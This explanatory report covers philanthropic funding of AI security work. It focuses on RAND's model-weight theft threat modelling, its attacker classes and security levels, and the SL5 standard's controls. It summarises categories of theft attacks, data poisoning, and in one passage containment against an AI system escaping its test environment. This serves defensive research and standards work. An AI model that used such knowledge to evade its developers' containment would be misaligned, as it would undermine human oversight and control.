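# Philanthropic funding of AI security research, talent and standards

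## What is AI security philanthropy, and who pays for it?

AI security philanthropy is charitable money spent on protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Since about 2018, a small group of donors has paid for draft security standards, protective hardware, training programmes, work at think tanks and research on how attackers might steal AI models. Most are safety-oriented funders, meaning that they give to AI work mainly to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They also pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

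### Weights, and why a donor would care about them

A thief would most want an AI company's model weights, a very large file of the numbers a model learns in training. The weights hold nearly everything the company paid for in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the nonprofit policy research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of the network, but many engineers have to know it, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

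Developers want to protect the money they have invested in a model, while donors worry about the harm a stolen copy could do to the public. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of these controls bind a person who runs a stolen copy on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time; the cases it cites involved Meta and Mistral. If a future model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the harm from a leak would fall mostly on people who had no dealings with the developer. A company guarding its own investment may therefore buy less protection than the public needs, and donors hope to fill this gap. Developers could pay for better security themselves, and it is hard to establish whether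 they would have done so without the donors.

Some people in the field consider security more central to AI safety than this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states, "A safe future routes through strong security and containment of frontier AI development." Containment addresses a further worry, that an AI system might escape its developers' test environment. Some of the barriers that stop a thief from copying weights out of a data centre would also hinder a model trying to escape.

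RAND sorted attackers into five grades of capability, with the help of expert interviews, and defined a security level (SL) against each:

- An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, including hobbyists and people who try the same crude attack on everyone.
- At SL2 a system can probably stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target and will make only a moderate effort.
- SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
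- SL4 is protection against most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top countries can run more than a hundred times a year.
- An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The hedge in the last definition is RAND's, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Each level includes the measures of those below it. The scale relates precautions to attackers, but RAND did not specify which models should have which level.

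Besides model weights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better are also worth protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five-step scheme to them. A person can pass on some of these insights in a short conversation, without copying a file, so keeping them from a capable state could require isolated buildings and limits on staff travel.

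### What counts

Funders use the word "security" loosely. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), first published under the organisation's old name, Open Philanthropy, includes statistics on computing power, online courses and doctoral scholarships, very little of which concerns protection against intruders.

This report covers the protection of AI systems from attackers, which is distinct from two other kinds of computer security work. One measures how well an AI system can itself break into computers. For example, Open Philanthropy paid Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of hacking tests. Cybench doesn't make a model's weights harder to steal, but it is relevant to protection because a developer who knows that a model is a skilled hacker has more reason to secure it. The other kind uses AI to defend ordinary software and networks,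 for example by finding and repairing flaws before criminals exploit them. This may make a hospital safer without making the AI company's own data centre more secure.

Some grants are hard to classify. Open Philanthropy also supported Theorem, a company working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The stated purpose was to make AI-written code reliable. Such tools could improve the security of the systems that hold model weights, a bank's payment software, or both.

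It helps to count AI security philanthropy both narrowly and broadly. The narrow count includes only grants aimed at protecting AI systems. The broad count adds formal verification, chip governance (controls on who may use advanced AI chips and for what), tests of AI hacking ability, and general support for organisations that do security work among other things. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public grants table has a recent example of each. In the fund's 2026 round, the hardware company TamperSec received $274,000 from the donor Jaan Tallinn and $324,000 from the donor Dustin Moskovitz for "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection", which falls within the narrow count. James Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification received $9,000 from Tallinn and $198,000 from Moskovitz, and belongs only in the broad count.

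TamperSec also appears in the fund's 2024 round on protective chip hardware, where its only listed purpose is general support. Payor's 2025 entry is for "research led by James Payor" and doesn't mention verification. Sorting the table by purpose alone would classify the same recipients differently from year to year, so both counts rely partly on knowledge of what the recipients do.

### The funders

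The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Between 2014 and its renaming, it directed more than $4 billion to all its causes (Coefficient Giving 2025). It mostly recommends grants that Good Ventures pays for, but it also advises more than 20 other donors on AI. As part of its work on protecting AI systems, it has funded two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, to study threats to model weights and ways to enforce rules through the chips themselves.

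The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, independent assessors judge them, and donors then pay. For most of its history the donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. SFF started in 2019 with roughly $2 million that came from his gifts to another charity. Dustin Moskovitz joined him as a funder in the 2026 round.

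Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund are smaller than Coefficient Giving and independent of it. Longview, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give but also runs its own funds. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, set up the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to pool money from several donors and spend it quickly on urgent gaps. Both descriptions come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose compiler warns that many of its figures are best guesses. The bulletin lists $10 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2025, which seems to be a yearly average of the $30 million the fund had raised over three years. Its total spending is not public.

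Unlike the other funders described here, the AI Safety Fund receives money from AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the contributors as those four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the grants directly since then, so an association of AI companies now funds independent research on AI companies' products. The fund has made two rounds of grants and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects. Its stated aims are responsible development, lower risk to "public safety and security", and standard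 tests of AI models by third parties. That phrase refers to the public's security, so each project has to be checked before its grant can be counted as AI security in either sense.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder whose subjects include cybersecurity. The bulletin's compiler expected it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. It is unclear from the bulletin whether any of this money will go towards protecting AI systems, as opposed to using them for defence.

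Some of these funders share donors or fund one another, so adding up what each reports would count some dollars twice. Moskovitz's money comes through Good Ventures and now also SFF, and Tallinn's comes through SFF and the AI Safety Fund. In 2024, SFF made two grants totalling $1.2 million to Longview, which is itself a funder. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI thanks Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and a Georgetown University centre that Coefficient Giving has also supported.

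### How the money moves

How much outsiders can learn about a payment's purpose depends on its form. They can learn the least about discretionary gifts, because the head of the recipient organisation chooses how to spend the money and that choice may leave no public record. The funding statement in RAND's report on model weights is a single sentence crediting "gifts from RAND supporters", with no donors named and no amounts given.

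A project grant funds a named piece of work, such as Cybench, and the funder usually, but not always, publishes the recipient, date and amount. The bulletin's compiler found 226 AI grants for 2025 on Coefficient Giving's website but could not say how much more the funder had given without publishing it. A published entry can also mislead readers about where an idea came from. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff describe choosing a gap in the field, finding someone to found an organisation to fill it, and helping that person start. Outsiders cannot tell the resulting grant from one made in response to an application.

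A funder that issues a request for proposals has to state its purpose before anyone applies. For example, the AI Safety Fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) invited technical research on the risks of AI systems used in biology. Outsiders can compare such a call with the resulting grants to see which topics received funding. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls so that staff could spend more time recruiting founders, which may well be a better use of their time but gives outsiders less to check.

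The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most elaborate method. Each assessor enters a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The donor enters similar curves for the assessors, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. Software combines the two sets of curves into recommended sums, and the donor can make final adjustments. Some applicants receive an advance, called a speculation grant, before the round ends. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve assessors and breaks down each sum by the group of assessors who recommended it.

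This shows in detail who wanted to pay, but very little about what the money was for. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center was recommended for $1,022,000 in that round, of which $749,000 came from three assessors on a track titled "Freedom". The recorded purpose is general support of the centre, so outsiders cannot tell what share, if any, went to protecting AI systems.

Some of SFF's sums are also conditional. In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, in which the donor promises to match what the recipient raises elsewhere, at a fixed rate and up to a limit. If a donor pledges $100,000 at one to one and the recipient raises $60,000, the donor owes $60,000. Matching pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025, so treating the table as a list of payments will overstate what the recipients got.

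A prize reverses the usual order, since the donor announces a result and then pays whoever achieves it. SFF's sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, is offering between $5 million and $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI developers that look for security risks before a model's release. Prizes can also reward existing work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* that it had awarded $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences to eight sets of tests for AI risk. Cybench won one of the three first prizes of $50,000. Such an award shows outsiders what the judges valued but not who funded the work, which in Cybench's case was at least partly Open Philanthropy.

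## How did philanthropic money support RAND's work on protecting model weights?

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy made six gifts to RAND, totalling $32 million, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend each gift. During this period, RAND published its report on securing model weights and credited unnamed supporters with paying for it. Open Philanthropy later listed work of this kind among its successes, so its money very probably helped, but the public records don't show how much.

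### The gifts and their stated purposes

The first gift was $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Matheny had worked on technology and security at IARPA (a research agency of the US intelligence services), at a Georgetown University centre and in the White House. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* gives this record as the main reason for confidence that RAND would use the money well.

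Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both published entries for the gifts that followed, so the same gift can appear twice. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Open Philanthropy's entry of the same title record a single gift of $10.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a $2.5 million gift made in April 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a separate gift of the same amount made in May 2025.

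Two of the gifts are listed without dates, so their dates here come from other entries. The first gift's date comes from the October 2023 entry, which refers to support in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's August 2024 gift, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, and its May 2025 gift both followed "July 2024 support", and the undated $5 million gift is the only listed gift that fits.

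The table also includes SFF's 2025 recommendation, which Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists as $1,000,000 outright and $22,000 in matching pledges.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Stated use | Where the word "security" appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $5.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Topic of the research fund |
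| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a centre for China studies | Topic of the research fund |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Topic of the research fund |
| July 2024 (inferred) | Open Philanthropy | $5 million | Several "emerging technology initiatives" | Not in the gift's title |
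| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Name of the centre |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Topic of the research fund |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,000,000 plus $22,000 in matching pledges | General support of the Technology and Security Policy Center | Name of the centre |

The descriptions of five of Open Philanthropy's six gifts include the word "security", but none of the uses listed in the table refers to model weights, computer security or theft. The research fund's topic was "emerging technology and security priorities", and its purpose was to inform policymakers, so "security" there probably means national security. The fund could equally have paid for a study of weight theft, chip exports or drones.

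Open Philanthropy also recommended a $14 million gift for RAND's work on biosecurity, again at Matheny's discretion. RAND's Meselson Center, which produced the weights report, studied both biological threats and emerging technologies, so the biosecurity gift may have helped to maintain the centre.

The other is Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative, raised about $38 million for Canary. About $17 million was for METR, leaving about $21 million for RAND and any shared costs. Canary develops tests for dangerous capabilities, and RAND's *Canary* describes its work as risk evaluation and biosecurity research. As with Cybench, these tests don't protect a model's weights, so the money falls outside the narrow count.

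The total is also unclear from tax records. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a digest of US tax filings, attributes $39.3 million to Good Ventures in nine grants to RAND over 2023 and 2024. The gifts in the table for those years come to $29.5 million in five payments. Adding the $14 million for biosecurity would bring the total to $43.5 million, which exceeds the digest's figure. Instalments paid in other years or unannounced gifts might explain the difference.

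### How RAND made the 2024 report

RAND published an interim report on model weights in 2023 and the final version in 2024. The final version's six authors included five RAND researchers and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security company. Their main source was a set of interviews with 32 experts:

- eight senior information security staff at leading AI companies
- six other senior staff at those companies
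- six government specialists in information security for national security
- six prominent experts from the information security industry
- four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations
- two specialists in insider threats.

Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked for the companies that the report was meant to advise. They know best how a large AI developer stores and uses its weights, but they also have an interest in what outsiders come to regard as adequate protection. The report combines the interviewees' views into one account, so readers cannot tell whether company staff gave systematically different answers from government specialists.

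The authors first defined the five grades of attacker behind the security levels. They called these grades classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and based them on people, time and money. The later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes the classes in full.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
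| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but much better access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, with state resources | Years | Up to $1 billion |

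RAND then catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include ordinary attacks, such as exploiting software that a company has failed to update, as well as bribery, planting a job candidate and armed break-ins. RAND included an attack if there was public evidence that somebody had carried it out, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. It also included a few that several experts said had happened in secret. Some of the tools are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

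The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They saw the draft scores, suggested changes and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the authors' estimates of the central opinion, not strict averages. The authors overruled an expert only when evidence directly contradicted a claim, for example when someone called an attack impossible for a group that had already carried it out.

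Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If an attack had a one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeated attempts matter most for OC4, because the top states can run many such operations each year.

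Finally, RAND used the scores to build a benchmark for each security level, listing the minimum measures a company would probably need. A measure against an attack belongs to the lowest level at which the matching class of attacker scores above 1. Suppose an attack scores 1 for the first three classes and 3 for OC4. A company aiming for SL3 can ignore it, but one aiming for SL4 needs a defence. Eight of the 38 attacks were out of reach for the first three classes and feasible for at least one of the top two. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

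At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, logs every sensitive use and tracks copies across its network. SL3 adds protection against the company's own staff, who can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes, and at one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to transfer.

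The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their views differed widely on whether states could collect unknown software flaws in large numbers, or read secrets from a machine's stray signals. They agreed that insiders were a serious risk and that nobody knew much about attacks specific to AI. RAND warned that its scores might be too low, because the public never hears about most state operations. The benchmarks are therefore less certain for SL4 and SL5 than for SL1 to SL3, and SL4 and SL5 matter most to donors who worry about theft by a hostile government.

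RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and left writing standards to later projects, including its own work on SL3. Several AI companies had promised security in proportion to a model's danger, often naming the kinds of attacker they meant to stop, but RAND found no concrete plans for how to do it. With the benchmarks, a donor who wanted companies to keep such promises could point to a list of measures.

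### From weights to algorithmic insights

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the earlier method to algorithmic insights, which someone can reveal in conversation even if there is a limit on how fast data can leave a building. Their definition covers ways to train a model, to improve it after training and to run it more efficiently. It excludes weights, raw data and knowledge that is already public.

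Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model straight away, while someone who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers but can use the method for every later model. Such methods can be very valuable. According to an estimate cited in the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

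RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could reduce the risk. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels where the proposed defences were too weak or stricter than necessary. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale, so a high score may reflect broad agreement that an attack is possible more than how easy it is. The panel was also smaller than the one for the weights report.

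The result was a catalogue of 44 attacks, six of them new. The new ones include learning secrets from former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources. They also rated several attacks, such as using exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs because these depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

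The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people know a whole method. The first two levels are largely good ordinary practice, while the third adds formal data classification and a programme against insider threats. A company need not choose the same level for everything. It might protect its weights to level four and its insights only to level two if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

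This report has a fuller funding statement than its predecessor. RAND initiated the work itself and funded it with "income from operations and gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters". It directed readers to a list of donors and stated that the donors had no influence over the findings. Readers can therefore see who might have contributed, but it is no easier to find out how much any donor paid, since the statement also includes RAND's own income.

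RAND says the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which produced the 2026 report, builds on two older centres, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. Open Philanthropy had supported the Technology and Security Policy Center by name and had funded biosecurity work, one of the Meselson Center's main subjects. Gifts for either purpose could have contributed to the later research on AI secrets.

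### Tracing the money to the report

RAND's 2024 report names no donors. The clearest link to a particular donor is an October 2025 article by Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy. The funder listed its support for RAND and the Center for a New American Security among its past achievements, and gave "comprehensive threat modeling for model weight security" as one of two examples of the work. It did not name a report or gift, but the description closely fits the 2024 report, which covers 38 attacks by five classes of attacker.

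The dates are also consistent with Open Philanthropy having helped fund the report. RAND made small revisions to the final report in June 2024, so it was finished by then. Open Philanthropy had by that time made three of the six AI gifts, totaling $18.5 million, and all three included money for the research fund on technology and security. The remaining $13.5 million came too late to pay for the report, unless RAND used it to cover earlier costs.

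Matheny, who decided how to spend the gifts, also co-wrote the interim report. RAND thanked him and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for their help with the final version. The thanks to Karnofsky don't prove that Open Philanthropy paid for the work. But Matheny clearly knew about the research and thought it worth his time, which makes it more likely that some of the gift money went to it.

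Altogether, this is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's gifts helped support RAND's work on weight security. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for the report or was its only donor. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists several other sources of unrestricted gifts for the 2025 financial year, including Longview. It puts the money recommended by Coefficient Giving in the same group and Tallinn's among directed gifts. It names donors of $100,000 or more but doesn't connect them to particular reports.

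Even a receipt showing that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the report would not establish whether RAND would have produced it anyway. If Matheny would otherwise have used another donor's unrestricted gift, Open Philanthropy's money would have freed that gift for something else, and its real effect would have been whatever RAND did with the freed money, perhaps adding a few places on the training programme. If RAND had no other money to spare, the report would not exist without Open Philanthropy. RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions too new or too complex for its clients to pay for, so the report probably needed donors of some kind, though not necessarily this one.

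The cost of the report is also unknown. The $18.5 million also paid for a training programme, support for a graduate school, a centre for China studies and other research, and Open Philanthropy did not publish how it was divided. Some of the report's costs may have come from the biosecurity gift or from other donors. Many of the experts may have given their time for free, in which case even RAND's accounts would understate the resources involved. Dividing the gifts by the number of reports would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of the report's cost.

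An earlier grant shows how much more a funder can disclose. In 2014, Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 for a report on legalising marijuana in Vermont. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains that the RAND researcher in charge thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000 and that the state had found $20,000, so the grant covered exactly the difference. The law required a report in any case, so the funder expected that without its money Vermont would have hired cheaper and probably less experienced researchers. The funder also had a reservation about the price, calling RAND's rates "fairly high". These details let outsiders assess the decision and disagree with it.

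Open Philanthropy had a reason to work differently on AI. Berger and Oehlsen wrote on its behalf in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the field was so young that few actions were obviously useful, so it aimed to give recipients considerable freedom. In 2023, a detailed proposal for a study of weight theft might have been hard to write, and a research leader who already had funding could start without one. The drawback is that outsiders cannot work out what a particular result cost.

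This also affects how to count the $32 million. The broad count can include it as general support. For the narrow count, which covers only money for protecting AI systems, the correct figure is probably above zero and certainly well below $32 million, because much of the money had other stated uses and some went to a graduate school.

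## Who paid to turn security levels into standards and inspections?

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both publicly supported the main effort to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a standard. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended that they give a total of $439,000 to the organisation behind it. Six people wrote the first version and about a hundred others advised them, so the work almost certainly cost more than that. Any other donors are unknown. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting AI companies to inspect one another's security.

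### Why a level is not yet a standard

RAND defined SL5 by the attackers that a system could plausibly stop, so an engineer whose employer wants SL5 still has to work out what to build. An auditor has a harder problem, because nobody will stage an attack by a thousand experts with a billion dollars to test the system. Both need controls, which are specific precautions such as a locked door or a rule that two people must approve copying a file. An engineer can install a control, and an auditor can check whether it is there and whether staff follow it.

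RAND's benchmarks are a partial step toward standards and inspections, and RAND took on a standard for SL3 as a separate project. SL3 is probably an easier place to start than SL5, because RAND's experts disagreed so much about state attackers. If donors paid for this work, their money probably came through the discretionary gifts to RAND, so the amount is unknown.

Existing standards fit AI data centres poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys the most widely used ones, including ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The think tank looked for assumptions in these standards that don't hold for AI data centres, such as those about how a data centre is laid out and what its defenders can see.

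A company might install every control in a good standard and still lose its weights to an attack that its writers hadn't thought of. Passing an audit would show that the company took the agreed precautions, but experts would still have to judge whether those precautions would stop a hostile state.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart, its senior director, led it with Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive. They wanted leading AI companies to prepare in advance so that they could switch to SL5 soon after deciding they needed it, rather than adopt it immediately. The Institute gives the switching time as three to six months. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, give it as six months and want companies to have this option by 2028 or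 2029.

The task force has an executive track and a technical track. In the executive track, executives from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators discuss obstacles and strategy with national security officials. In the technical track, engineers and researchers work on the technical problems in five groups: machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. According to the Institute's page, the two tracks have about 50 participants in total. By March 2026, the technical track alone had 100.

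The advisers thanked in the standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Like many of RAND's interviewees, many of these advisers work for companies that would have to follow the advice. This probably makes the controls more practical, but it also gives the companies a chance to argue against expensive ones. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

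The task force has since gained its own organisation. In SFF's 2026 round, the grantee and the charity receiving the money are both called "Security Level 5", so the task force could take donations without going through the Institute. Reiner remained one of the standard's six authors.

The Institute also planned to prototype new security measures for whole clusters of AI chips and to propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency.

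### How the standard works

Version 0.1 of the standard came out in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST left blanks in many of the entries because it wrote them for all kinds of organisations. An overlay selects entries for one kind of system, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. Thiergart and colleagues kept NIST's wording and printed their additions separately, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

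The first version, 0.1, covers only part of what SL5 would need, concentrating on the items that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a trained workforce. The plan is to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an earlier draft, also started from Impact Level 6 and added a baseline for SL5 with optional extras.

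The six-month switch depends on this preparation. A company can change its software settings in six months, but it probably can't construct a shielded building or persuade a supplier to redesign a chip. For example, one proposal is for AI chips to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends on a protected area of the host computer's processor. Chip makers also don't design against physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so an AI company has to raise such problems while the supplier is still planning the chip.

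The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. The March draft has the same families. Its first five, which cover access, configuration, device identity, buildings and programme management, contain only ten controls. If the March draft also has 43 controls, the other 33 cover staff, purchasing, supply chains, communications and system integrity.

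Each control has a code. In AC-3(2), "AC" stands for access control, "3" is a control within that family and "(2)" is an extension of it. NIST's text for AC-3(2) requires approval from two authorised people for certain actions, which it leaves blank for organisations to fill in. The SL5 guidance emphasises actions that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of the standard's five staff clearances. It also calls for technical enforcement, such as giving each person only part of a secret. An engineer could build this, and an auditor could test it by asking one person to try to copy the weights alone.

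CM-7(5) allows only software on an approved list. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network where machines can read the weights directly. Every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. This rule would make research very slow if it applied everywhere, so Thiergart and colleagues let researchers run unreviewed code elsewhere on the SL5 network, on confined machines with few privileges. AI systems could run their own experiments there too.

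PE-2(3) restricts who may walk around a building without an escort. NIST lists possible conditions, and the SL5 standard requires its highest level of clearance. At least two people with that clearance must be present in the protected areas at all times. Everyone else, including visiting suppliers and staff with the second-highest clearance, needs an escort, and the company must log what they do.

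Some controls are much harder to check. AC-4(15) requires a company to screen outside data for material designed to corrupt or trick an AI model, such as poisoned training examples. The paper acknowledges that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. It therefore requires companies to hold outside data in a separate staging area and asks them to invest in detection research. An auditor can confirm that the staging area exists, but not that the filter would catch material planted by a skilled government.

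### Is SL5 too costly, or impossible without a government?

Critics can fairly object that SL5 would be expensive. Its network has no connection to outside networks. Its protected areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, as well as shielding against stray radio signals, and generally cannot have windows. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, and within 15 if it is in approved containers.

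Weight Enclaves also make research harder, though less visibly. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing data makes it hard to remove the weights even if other defences fail. To send another enclave more data than the limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites. They suggest sites might exchange updates once a day on physical media, but they call the idea speculative and ask for better ones.

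Their main reply to the cost objection is that this level of security needs bold measures, and that engineers can find cheaper, more practical ways to implement them. They also expect the first users to be companies close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would gain more from running its models internally than from selling access to them, so it would lose less by cutting them off from the internet than a company that depends on customers would.

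Keeping the option to switch later saves less money than it might seem. A company that does this can put off working under the strictest rules, but it has to start early on buildings, hardware and staff, which are probably among the most expensive parts. The paper argues that waiting would remove the choice altogether, since a company can't add these things at short notice. This argument is convincing for a company that expects to need SL5 within a few years, but much weaker for one that doubts it ever will.

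The other objection is that no private company could reach SL5 alone. The authors largely agree. They describe their scheme for vetting staff as the best imitation of government clearances that private companies could feasibly manage, and they leave open whether it would be good enough. A government can draw on intelligence files that an employer never sees, which matters when the adversary is a foreign state with years to recruit or plant an insider. The authors suggest that companies might get help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws.

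Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. If Nevo is right, philanthropists can pay for designs and prototypes, but only a government can complete the work. Nevo co-wrote the RAND report that defined the levels, so this objection doesn't come only from people who doubt the idea of security levels.

The Institute for Security and Technology considers it likely that, on the present course, AI companies will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, which is also the earliest year its drafters hope SL5 will be available.

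### The known and unknown money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the clearest figures for standards work.

| Recipient | Round | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Level 5 | 2026 | $34,000 | $405,000 |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | 2025 | $228,000 plus $100,000 in matching pledges | None |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | 2026 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
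| Collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | 2025 | $141,000 | None |
| Collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | 2026 | $57,000 | None |

The Security Level 5 grants belong in the narrow count because the organisation's whole purpose is to protect AI systems. The other grants fit only the broad count, because the Berkeley centre studies many aspects of cybersecurity and AI standards can cover subjects such as fairness or testing. All the entries are for general support.

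SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million in the main 2026 round, and Security Level 5's share was about 0.7%. Moskovitz provided 92% of that share. Without him, the organisation might have received very little from SFF, or Tallinn might have given more.

These grants probably don't explain how the standard came about. It appeared in March 2026, a year after the task force began, and much or all of the 2026 money may have arrived after that. Tallinn may also have given the Institute $400,000 in 2024, but that figure is unconfirmed. The gift would predate the task force, though the Institute could have saved some of it for the project.

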